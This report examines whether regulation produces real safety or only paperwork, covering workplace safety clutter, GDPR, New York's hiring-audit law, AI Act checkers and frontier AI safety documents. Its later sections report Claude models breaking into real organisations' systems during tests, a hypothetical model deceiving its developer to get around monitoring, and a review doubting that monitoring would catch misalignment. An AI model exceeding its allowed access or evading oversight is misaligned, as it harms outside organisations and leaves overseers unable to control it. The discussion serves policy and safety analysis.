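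*Nuclear Goldilocks* (Wright, 2014) quotes Lochbaum's earlier claim that the burden on plant owners almost certainly "pales in comparison" with what the public bears from the "cumulative effects of non-regulation". This may be true, but Lochbaum didn't measure those effects. The industry also didn't measure the safety work it said it had lost.

### Safety clutter in workplaces

In 2018 the Australian researchers Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker gave useless safety work a name, "safety clutter". They meant procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the actual work safer. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter*, a 2026 study of construction, treat the earlier paper as the foundation of the field and describe it as mainly theoretical. It sets out three ways in which clutter arises:

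- *Duplication.* People do several similar things that serve the same purpose, such as recording one hazard on two forms.
- *Generalisation.* A rule spreads beyond the work it suits. Office staff may have to follow protocols that someone wrote for high-risk work in the field.
- *Over-specification.* A simple precaution becomes so detailed that following the procedure takes more effort than the precaution itself.

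Safety clutter persists because adding a safety activity is easier than removing one. Accidents and outside audits give managers reasons to add activities, but few events give them a reason to remove any. In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk for an Australian workplace regulator, Provan (2020) says that anyone who questions a form risks looking as if they don't care about safety.

Provan's best example comes from a mine where workers had to fill in a hazard card before each job. Managers told him they knew the system worked because everyone completed the cards. He and the staff went through a month's supply, about 8,000 cards, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so the worker did it and went back to ticking the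 boxes.

This is an example of paper compliance, but it comes from only one mine. The cards might also have made some workers stop and think without writing anything down. Provan also says that clutter makes organisations less safe, for instance because workers who see many useless rules stop taking the useful ones seriously. That is plausible, but he gives no accident figures to support it.

Lim, Lingard and colleagues at RMIT University in Melbourne have since looked for clutter in Australian construction. *Decluttering Safety* (2025) draws on interviews with 18 people from contractors, clients, regulators, unions, an employers' association and a consultancy. One contractor reported spending up to 70% of some weeks on administration and 30% on site. Another described taking four safety staff off a site to deal with paperwork, and losing their influence on how people there behaved. These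 are among the most direct descriptions of paperwork crowding out safety work in any industry, but they are individual recollections, with no records of how many hazards the absent staff would have caught.

Much of the paperwork described in the interviews didn't come from the law, which also complicates the case against regulation. One union representative pointed out that the construction rules require a written method statement only for high-risk work. Companies had extended theirs to parking the car and walking to the gate. Clients ran their own audits, nine of them in 20 days at one contractor, and lawyers encouraged companies to document everything in case of prosecution. Repealing a rule wouldn't necessarily remove the forms that people had added to it.

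Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with safety practitioners and observed work at 11 construction sites to classify the clutter they found. They argue that clutter is usually a feature of an activity, not the whole activity. For example, a meeting before work starts may be useful even though the third meeting that morning is not. At one site, the first meeting began at 6:25 and work didn't start until 9:25. They use the term "pure clutter" only for practices with no valid basis, such as using a company's total injury rate to predict deaths.

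They also warn that serious accidents can lead to safety clutter. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) summarises their point that companies often respond to an accident with broad requirements and then apply them to work without the same risk.

None of these studies measured accidents. Raheemy and colleagues say that they did not test whether removing clutter reduces serious injuries, and that what counts as clutter depends partly on who is asked. Lim and colleagues note that nobody has tested the effects of removing supposedly useless practices, some of which might protect people. The research makes a good case that clutter exists and wastes time, but a much weaker one that it causes injuries.

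### Detailed rules in hospitals and nursing homes

Tal Katz-Navon, Eitan Naveh and Zvi Stern came closer to measuring harm in *Safety Climate in Health Care Organizations* (2005). They asked hospital staff how detailed their unit's safety procedures were and compared the answers with the number of treatment errors. Units where staff saw the procedures as moderately detailed had fewer errors than units where staff saw them as either very sketchy or very detailed.

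This suggests that procedures help up to a point and then get in the way. But the errors could also be the cause, since a unit that makes many errors may write more procedures in response. Error counts also depend on what staff notice and report. The measure was how detailed staff thought the procedures were, so it may partly reflect how well the procedures suited the work.

In the late 1980s Australia began to inspect its nursing homes against 31 broad standards, including one that staff should respect residents' dignity. American homes had to meet more than 500 federal standards, plus state ones. John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite studied inspections in both countries over many years and brought the work together in *Regulating Aged Care* (2007).

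The researchers concluded that more precise standards made inspections less consistent. In Australia, independent assessors who rated the same homes mostly agreed with the official inspectors, while American ratings were less reliable. The researchers reasoned that nobody can check 500 standards in one visit, so each inspector concentrates on some of them. If two inspectors each check 100 of the 500 at random, only about 20 standards will be checked by both. With 31 standards, an inspector can consider all of them and talk to residents about each one.

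The researchers also described "ritualism", in which staff follow the required procedures but lose sight of their purpose. A home might document a full calendar of activities that few residents enjoy. This is close to paper compliance, and the researchers also saw it in Australia, where broad standards didn't prevent it.

The comparison measured the consistency of ratings and the conduct of inspections, so it doesn't establish that Australian residents suffered less harm. American regulation also had at least one major success in the same period. A 1987 federal law restricted physical restraints such as straps and belts, and the share of residents in restraints fell from about 40% in the late 1980s to under 5% by around 2010. The law was part of a dense system, but its restraint rule required a visible change in how staff treated residents.

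### Inspections that reduced injuries

The strongest evidence in favour of regulation comes from California, where the state's workplace-safety agency chose some high-hazard workplaces for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces that the agency randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

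Injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The researchers found no detectable effect on the businesses' jobs, sales, credit ratings or survival. They could have missed small losses, but probably not large ones.

Because the agency chose which workplaces to inspect at random, the difference is unlikely to come from inspectors visiting workplaces that were about to improve anyway. Few studies of regulation can rule this out. But every workplace had to follow the same rules, so the experiment shows the effect of enforcing rules, not of adding more. It also didn't measure how many hours the companies spent on compliance.

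California requires employers to have a written injury-prevention programme, train their workers, and find and fix hazards. John Mendeloff and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated this rule in 2012. When inspectors cited employers for failing to carry out specific parts, such as training or correcting hazards, injury rates fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Most citations were only for lacking a written programme, and those had no comparable effect. Inspectors didn't choose these employers at random, so this comparison is less reliable than the experiment, but it fits the idea that checking for a document does little by itself.

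Lori Bennear found a better result for mandatory documents in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). In the 1990s, 14 American states had laws that made factories draw up plans for reducing toxic pollution, though most didn't require factories to carry out the plans. Bennear compared factories in states with and without such laws as the laws came into force. She estimated that the planning requirement reduced toxic releases by nearly 30%, though the effect faded after about six years.

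Planning can apparently reveal savings or hazards that companies then choose to act on, and the fading effect makes sense if they find the easiest improvements first. But factories report their own releases, and they only have to report chemicals they use above a threshold amount. Bennear later found that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might reflect factories dropping below these thresholds and no longer having to report.

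### Which studies measure burden, and which measure harm

| Evidence | Measure of burden | Measure of harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of three nuclear rules | Money spent | None | Few plants, with confidential data |
| Lim and colleagues; Raheemy and colleagues | Descriptions of wasted time | None | No comparison group |
| Katz-Navon and colleagues | Staff's view of how detailed procedures are | Treatment errors | Cause and effect unclear |
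| Nursing-home comparison | Number and precision of standards | No direct measure | The countries differ in many other ways |
| Levine and colleagues | Effects on jobs, sales and survival | Injuries | Tests inspections, not the number of rules |
| Bennear | Whether a planning law applies | Toxic releases | Factories report their own releases |

Levine and colleagues come closest to measuring both burden and harm, though they measure burden only through the effects on business. Katz-Navon and colleagues relate a feature of the rules to errors, but they don't estimate the burden the rules impose. None of these studies tracks total burden and harm at the same companies as rules accumulate, which would be necessary to show that accumulation makes people less safe.

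The clutter studies and the Californian experiment also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover forms and meetings while the experiment covers inspections. A regulator could act on both by requiring fewer forms and inspecting more often. This would also fit the multitask model, in which paperwork displaces other work when officials reward only what they can see on paper.

### How far the lessons apply to software

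The Californian results are a better argument for testing AI products than for reviewing their documentation. An inspector on a building site can see a missing guardrail, but one who visits the X-ray company will see people at computers and a technical file. To do the equivalent of a site inspection, the inspector would have to run the software on scans the company has never seen.

Software also changes faster than most workplaces. Lim and colleagues heard about a company that still made drivers fill in journey forms after installing equipment that tracked every vehicle in real time. An AI developer that updates its product every month could easily end up with similar outdated paperwork, such as a risk file for a feature it has removed. But a software company can generate some of its records automatically, unlike a builder who has to document a conversation about scaffolding.

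Mistakes and corrections both spread further in software than on a building site. A new guardrail protects the people on one site, while a corrected X-ray model reaches every hospital that installs the update. Losing an hour of testing to paperwork could therefore do more harm than losing an hour of safety work on a building site, and a rule that makes the company find one serious fault could also do more good.

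Repeating the Californian experiment would require a record of harm that doesn't depend on inspectors. Levine and colleagues had one because injured workers file insurance claims. Patients' later scans could provide one for X-ray software, but hiring software has no such record.

Nuclear power is probably the closest comparison for the most severe risks from frontier models. Both industries have few companies and scarce experts, and their worst accidents would be so rare that years without one prove little. Researchers would therefore have to rely on near misses and on faults that developers find and fix. They would also need someone outside each company to check its risk estimates, because nuclear operators' estimates fell far below the NRC's.

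## Have data-protection and AI audit rules produced paper compliance?

Two sets of rules have applied to ordinary AI developers and their customers long enough for researchers to see how companies responded. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and New York City's law on hiring software has been in force since July 2023. Both led to notices and reports that did little for the people the rules were meant to protect, but the GDPR also changed how much data companies keep.

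### What companies did with their data

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared European companies with similar American ones that used the same cloud-computing provider. The monthly records run from 2015 to 2021 and cover storage, computing and prices paid, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements*. After the GDPR took effect, European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing relative to the American companies.

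The 26% fall in the European companies' data storage is relative to the American companies, so it could occur even if both groups stored more data. For example, storage could have doubled at the American companies and grown by 48% at the European ones. But paperwork alone wouldn't cause a relative fall of that size, so the study is strong evidence against the view that companies responded to the GDPR only by filling in forms. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law acted like a 20% increase in the cost of data, though it raised total production costs by less than 1%.

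The records come from one provider, so some companies may have moved data elsewhere. They also can't show whether people were better protected. If the X-ray company deletes old scans, a hacker has less to steal, but the company may have too few scans of women left to discover that its software works badly for them.

Changes at websites didn't last as long. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 sites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). A week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used 15% fewer outside services, such as advertising and visitor tracking. By the end of 2018, the number was back to its earlier level. Perhaps the sites had feared fines that didn't come, but the study can't confirm this.

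### Consent banners

Many websites use banners to ask visitors for permission to track them, and the GDPR sets the conditions for valid consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading banner suppliers against three minimum conditions: visitors had to agree by a clear action, refusing everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional boxes could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three.

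Most of the sites therefore appeared to comply but fell short of the law. Design details also affected how much data the sites could collect. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Enforcement later changed some banners. In January 2022 the French data-protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. Within months Google introduced a "reject all" button in Europe, though the rules on cookies were no shorter or fewer than before.

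### Waldman's account of privacy work

The legal scholar Ari Waldman thinks that much of privacy law has turned into paperwork. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he describes how companies pass their legal duties to compliance staff, who pass them on to lawyers and to software vendors that sell templates for privacy assessments and records. Drawing on Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance, he argues that the completed templates come to substitute for protection. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), he adds interviews with scores of technology workers and concludes that companies' routines steer even well-meaning employees towards products that collect a lot of data.

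Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more favourable view a decade earlier in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, and found that the officers had real influence on company decisions. Some of the disagreement probably comes from whom the researchers asked, because chief privacy officers know the company's policy but engineers are more likely to know whether anyone mentioned it when the team designed the product.

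Waldman's evidence is also compatible with the fall in storage. A company can delete old records because the GDPR makes them risky to keep, and still complete the privacy assessment for a new product only after the engineers have made every important decision. Interviews are good for finding out when a team completed the assessment, but much worse for estimating how common late assessments are. Waldman also didn't measure how much data the companies would have collected without the law.

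### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts people for hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and sets out the main duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer can use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates.

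The auditor, who must be independent, compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. For each group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If the tool advances 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.42/0.60 = 0.7. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

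Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7, keep using the tool and still comply, although it might be breaking federal or state discrimination law. The city was relying on publicity and the threat of action under those other laws to make employers choose fairer tools.

### The search for posted audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers.

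| | Employers | With a posted audit | With a posted notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **All** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

It is tempting to conclude that 95% of employers ignored the law, but the study doesn't support this. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. A missing audit may have several explanations:

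- *Non-use.* The employer has no such software.
- *Lawful opt-out.* The employer uses the software but gives its score too little weight for the law to apply.
- *Evasion.* The employer is covered and has no audit, or has one and keeps it secret.
- *Delay or poor visibility.* The employer is still looking for an auditor, or has put the audit where the students didn't find it.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which explanation applies. If 15 of the 267 employers with New York jobs used a covered tool, 14 audits would mean 93% compliance, but if 140 did, compliance would be 10%.

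Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs in order to comply. That is a real change in behaviour, but it reduces discrimination only if the people now making the decisions are less biased than the software was.

There is also some evidence of evasion. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. This can be rational, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 published measurements, although auditors interviewed for the companion study had said that many tools on the market, and perhaps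 most, fell below that level.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish numbers that could expose them to liability under discrimination law, so the two laws made each other less effective. But the field study observed responses to a single, weakly enforced rule, so it can't show what happens to companies that face a heavy burden from many rules.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting the audits that did appear, and by November 2024 they had found 116 in 44 reports. Just over half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The difference from the earlier study, which found nine low ratios, is less surprising than it looks, because each audit reports ratios for many groups and the later collection was much larger.

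Many audits revealed little about bias even when they followed the rules. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when an employer has too few records. Some of those tests used randomly generated scores. Such an audit would produce similar results for every group, however the tool treated real applicants. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies, so an audit on a bank's website may include few or none of the bank's own applicants.

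Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

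Suppose the tool selected 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, and another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. The published ratio for women would be 0.9. If all 20 were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.75, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.08, if it selected them all. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants are spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants. This second assumption is more realistic, but even then a reader can't tell which tools passed.

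One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. This is a fairly clear case of paper compliance, since the employer has a favourable audit report but nobody has learned much about the software.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings for the law's first two years. The city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department mostly waited for complaints, but when the comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their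 calls about hiring software never reached the department.

A complaint-based system was unlikely to work well anyway, because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a tool gave her a low score, how much weight the employer gave the score, or whether the law covered the tool. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. These steps could reveal more than reading another report. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a more aggressive department with a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff, and lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities.

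### Online checkers for the AI Act

Small developers who can't afford a lawyer may use a free online tool that tells them what the AI Act requires. One such tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 of these checkers and studied 12 that were public, popular and up to date with the Act's official text. Eight are questionnaires, two are chat assistants, and two analyse a model's test results or documentation.

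| Part of the AI Act | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | 10 |
| Whether a system is high-risk | 10 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 9 |
| Risk management; training data; technical documentation; human oversight | 5 each |
| Logs; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 each |
| Fundamental-rights assessment | 3 |

The checkers are therefore most useful to developers for identifying their product's category. They help much less with the work that follows, including the robustness and accuracy testing that made up the largest part of the Commission's cost estimate. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to users' answers covers the main technical duties for high-risk systems.

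Tao and colleagues also ran six invented cases, such as a CV-screening tool and a spam filter, through the eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained hedging words such as "may" or "likely". Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave the user no practical instruction. Some hedging is right because a questionnaire doesn't capture all the facts, but the reports often didn't explain which missing fact would resolve the uncertainty.

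The study gives no overall rate of agreement with the law, because the right answer often depends on details that the cases left open, but it does describe clear mistakes. One questionnaire classed any real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban covers only certain police uses in public places. A chat assistant wrongly classed a system as banned when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classed it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, an assistant changed its answer after the user objected. The new answer happened to be better, but a developer who wants a lighter classification could push for a wrong one.

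The makers of a spam filter may need only a correct classification. Most checkers would classify the X-ray company's software as high-risk, but the company could then file the report without testing the software on any women's scans. Tao and colleagues reasonably warn that this could create a false sense of compliance, but they studied the tools, not the people who use them. Some developers may take the result to a lawyer or start testing because of it. The tools may also have improved since Tao and colleagues selected them in September 2025.

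### What companies report about their time

Surveys could show whether developers spend their compliance time on testing or on documents, but industry surveys have tended to cover other questions. In 2022 the German initiative appliedAI and several partner associations asked 113 European AI start-ups what they expected from the draft AI Act, which nobody yet had to follow. Half expected it to slow innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU.

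In 2025 the consultancy Strand Partners surveyed businesses in 17 European countries for Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing. The businesses estimated that 40% of their IT spending went on compliance. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.3–3.3% of wages that Trebbi and colleagues found in American payroll data, even allowing for the different countries and for IT spending being a narrower budget than wages. The businesses' estimates depend heavily on whether managers count things they would have bought anyway, such as security software.

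A more useful survey would ask engineers how many hours they spent last month testing or changing the product to comply with a rule, how many they spent on documents, and which of this work they would have done anyway. Time records would be better, since people who dislike forms probably overestimate the hours they spend on them.

### Too many rules, vague rules or weak enforcement

Paper compliance can have at least three causes, though people often cite cases like these as proof that there is too much regulation. The evidence for those causes differs a lot.

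| Cause | How it produces paper compliance | Evidence from these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Too many rules | Staff have so many forms to complete that they have no time for the work behind them | Little; none of the studies compares companies under few rules with similar companies under many |
| Vague rules | Companies don't know what would satisfy the law, so they produce documents that look defensible | Moderate; New York's definition of a covered tool, and the AI Act's general requirements |
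| Weak enforcement | Nobody checks whether a document reflects the product | Strong; the comptroller's review, and Google's banner after the French fine |

Both AI laws are vague in places. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret their findings. An employer can therefore choose a narrow audit without breaking any rule.

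Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, argues that the AI Act is hard to apply because it relies on general principles and combines product safety with fundamental rights. The Act's regulatory sandboxes, where developers test products under an authority's supervision, could help by giving developers specific answers. But Ahern notes that products tested in a sandbox are not presumed to comply, and that interpretations of the Act might differ between national sandboxes.

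The causes can also reinforce each other. New York's vague definition made enforcement harder because the department first had to find out how much weight an employer gave to a score. Adding rules can also weaken enforcement if the regulator's staff doesn't grow to match. The department also enforces rules on subscriptions, hidden fees and working conditions, so the growing number of rules may have affected the regulator more than the employers.

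Local Law 144 wouldn't effectively ban biased tools even if all three causes were removed. A clear, well-enforced version would still require employers only to publish their ratios, not to improve them.

Researchers can now test how much enforcement matters in New York, because the department has become stricter while the audit requirement has stayed much the same. If many more employers publish audits based on their own applicants, weak enforcement was probably a large part of the problem. If most say their tools carry too little weight in decisions to be covered by the law, the vague definition matters more. Repeating the 2023 search of the same 391 employers would be an easy way to start, but researchers would also need to ask those without audits which tools they use and how.

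## Do frontier developers' safety documents reflect real risk reduction?

Frontier developers publish much longer safety documents than New York's employers do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the Claude models the company had built by mid-July, is 186 pages long. But a long document is still paper compliance if writing it doesn't change the models or how the company uses them.

### The duties in December 2026

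The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers that decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, have to show in some other way that they comply.

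California's frontier model act, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to follow California's act closely, and dropped the original rule that developers must hold back models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

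The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord isn't a law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees them all.

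| | Framework | Evaluation | Incident report | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The code requires a safety framework, which goes to the EU's AI Office | The Act requires testing, including adversarial testing | Serious incidents; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No general audit; the code asks for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Publish one, follow it and review it every year | Assess catastrophic risks as the framework describes, and publish a summary with each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
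| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | 72 hours | None |
| White House accord | Internal controls, with no duty to publish them | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | To the board's committee, not to a public authority | An independent outside auditor |

The accord has the broadest audit requirement of the four, but nobody can enforce it. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may have to start without them.

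The federal government also tests some models itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the government was keeping its framework for frontier models private, including the thresholds for deciding which models it covers. A presidential order from June lets the government classify the benchmarking process behind those decisions. Smaller developers worry that rules they can't read will favour the few companies that took part in the discussions. Because the framework is private, researchers can't measure how much it adds to the burden.

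### How far one document can serve several regulators

The framework is the easiest document to reuse. California and New York ask for nearly the same one. The EU's code calls for more detail, but the core is similar: which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, what results would worry it, and how it would respond. These frameworks match more closely than the two impact assessments for a hiring tool.

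Developers can probably reuse most of the testing as well. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, not to the products built on it. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so a developer that signs the code would in effect follow it everywhere. If so, developers do the additional testing once for the code, and the American laws mostly add the work of summarizing it.

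Incident reports are much harder to reuse across laws, because the laws define incidents differently. Suppose a chatbot gives medical advice that leads to one person's death. That could be a serious incident under EU law, but California's act probably wouldn't cover it, since the developer hadn't lost control of the model and the harm was far below the act's threshold for a catastrophe. Or suppose a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and nobody is hurt. California requires a report if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, while the EU's definition generally requires actual harm. The developer therefore needs people who can apply each definition within days, possibly while they are also trying to contain the problem.

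### Cases where a document or review changed something

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its misuse for biological and chemical weapons. The company's safety policy required these protections for models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had reached that level, but could no longer rule it out. This is good evidence that a safety policy can change what a developer does, although this policy was the company's own and no law then required it.

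Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives other examples in a reply to critics reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He says the company adopted strict biological safeguards after worrying results in trials of how much its models could help people make weapons, and that it delayed a model called Mythos. He says these decisions were costly. He chose the examples himself, and it is hard to know whether the company would have made the same decisions without any framework.

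Preparing evidence for outsiders also exposed a serious problem. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, staff collecting records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as severe. In the team-of-ten example, documents improve safety if the people preparing them find enough faults, and the fourth break-in was a fault found this way.

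The August risk report also discloses mistakes that a marketing document would leave out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including a case where a model was directly trained on misaligned behaviour and another where unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. These disclosures let outsiders ask what the company has fixed, but they don't show that the report caused the fixes, because the engineers may have made them as soon as they noticed the mistakes.

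A review can also improve a document without changing anything else. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and criticised some of the reasoning. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second. The review gave readers a better argument, which wouldn't by itself make the model safer.

### Cases where the wording became the issue

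SB 53 makes a developer follow the framework it publishes. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity ability as "high", and the group read the company's framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it would clarify it. Outsiders would need internal records from before the release to tell whether OpenAI had always read the framework this way or changed its reading to fit the release.

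Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company intends to do, while a separate "frontier compliance framework" is meant to satisfy the law. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, calls the framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on models that the company uses only internally. He also criticises the policy's third version, from February 2026, for dropping the commitment to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that risks were under control. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

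Letting developers revise their promises has some value, since a promise written in 2023 may not suit the models of 2026. But a developer that can revise its promises whenever they become restrictive isn't much constrained by them. The August report lists updated thresholds for two dangers: the automation of AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. The new thresholds may be more sensible than the old ones, but they would be easier to trust if the company didn't also decide whether its models had crossed them.

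Calvin's list also includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic wrote that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic revised this view in September, after lawmakers had read the more reassuring account. Its later, more careful assessment judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

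### METR's review of the risk report

The August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. It supported the rating with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably catch harmful behaviour. Three METR researchers checked this argument against Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

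Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

A correct conclusion can therefore rest on a weak argument. Let p be the chance, before anyone reads the report, that the risk is low. Let a be the chance that the company reports a low risk when that is true, and b the chance that it reports a low risk when the risk is actually high. After reading a report of low risk, the reader should put the chance that it is right at

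pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose p is 90% and a is 95%. If the company's methods are good and b is only 10%, the report raises the reader's confidence from 90% to about 99%. If the methods often miss hidden problems and b is 60%, the reader's confidence rises only to about 93%. METR's doubt about the methods is a doubt that b is low, and a longer report doesn't lower b unless the extra pages describe better tests.

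METR's reason for agreeing will also become less convincing as models improve. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, a much more capable model could be far more dangerous with the same safeguards and nearly the same report.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. However, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal report, called their review "relatively lightweight", and worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing when it checked the review, and the conclusions didn't change.

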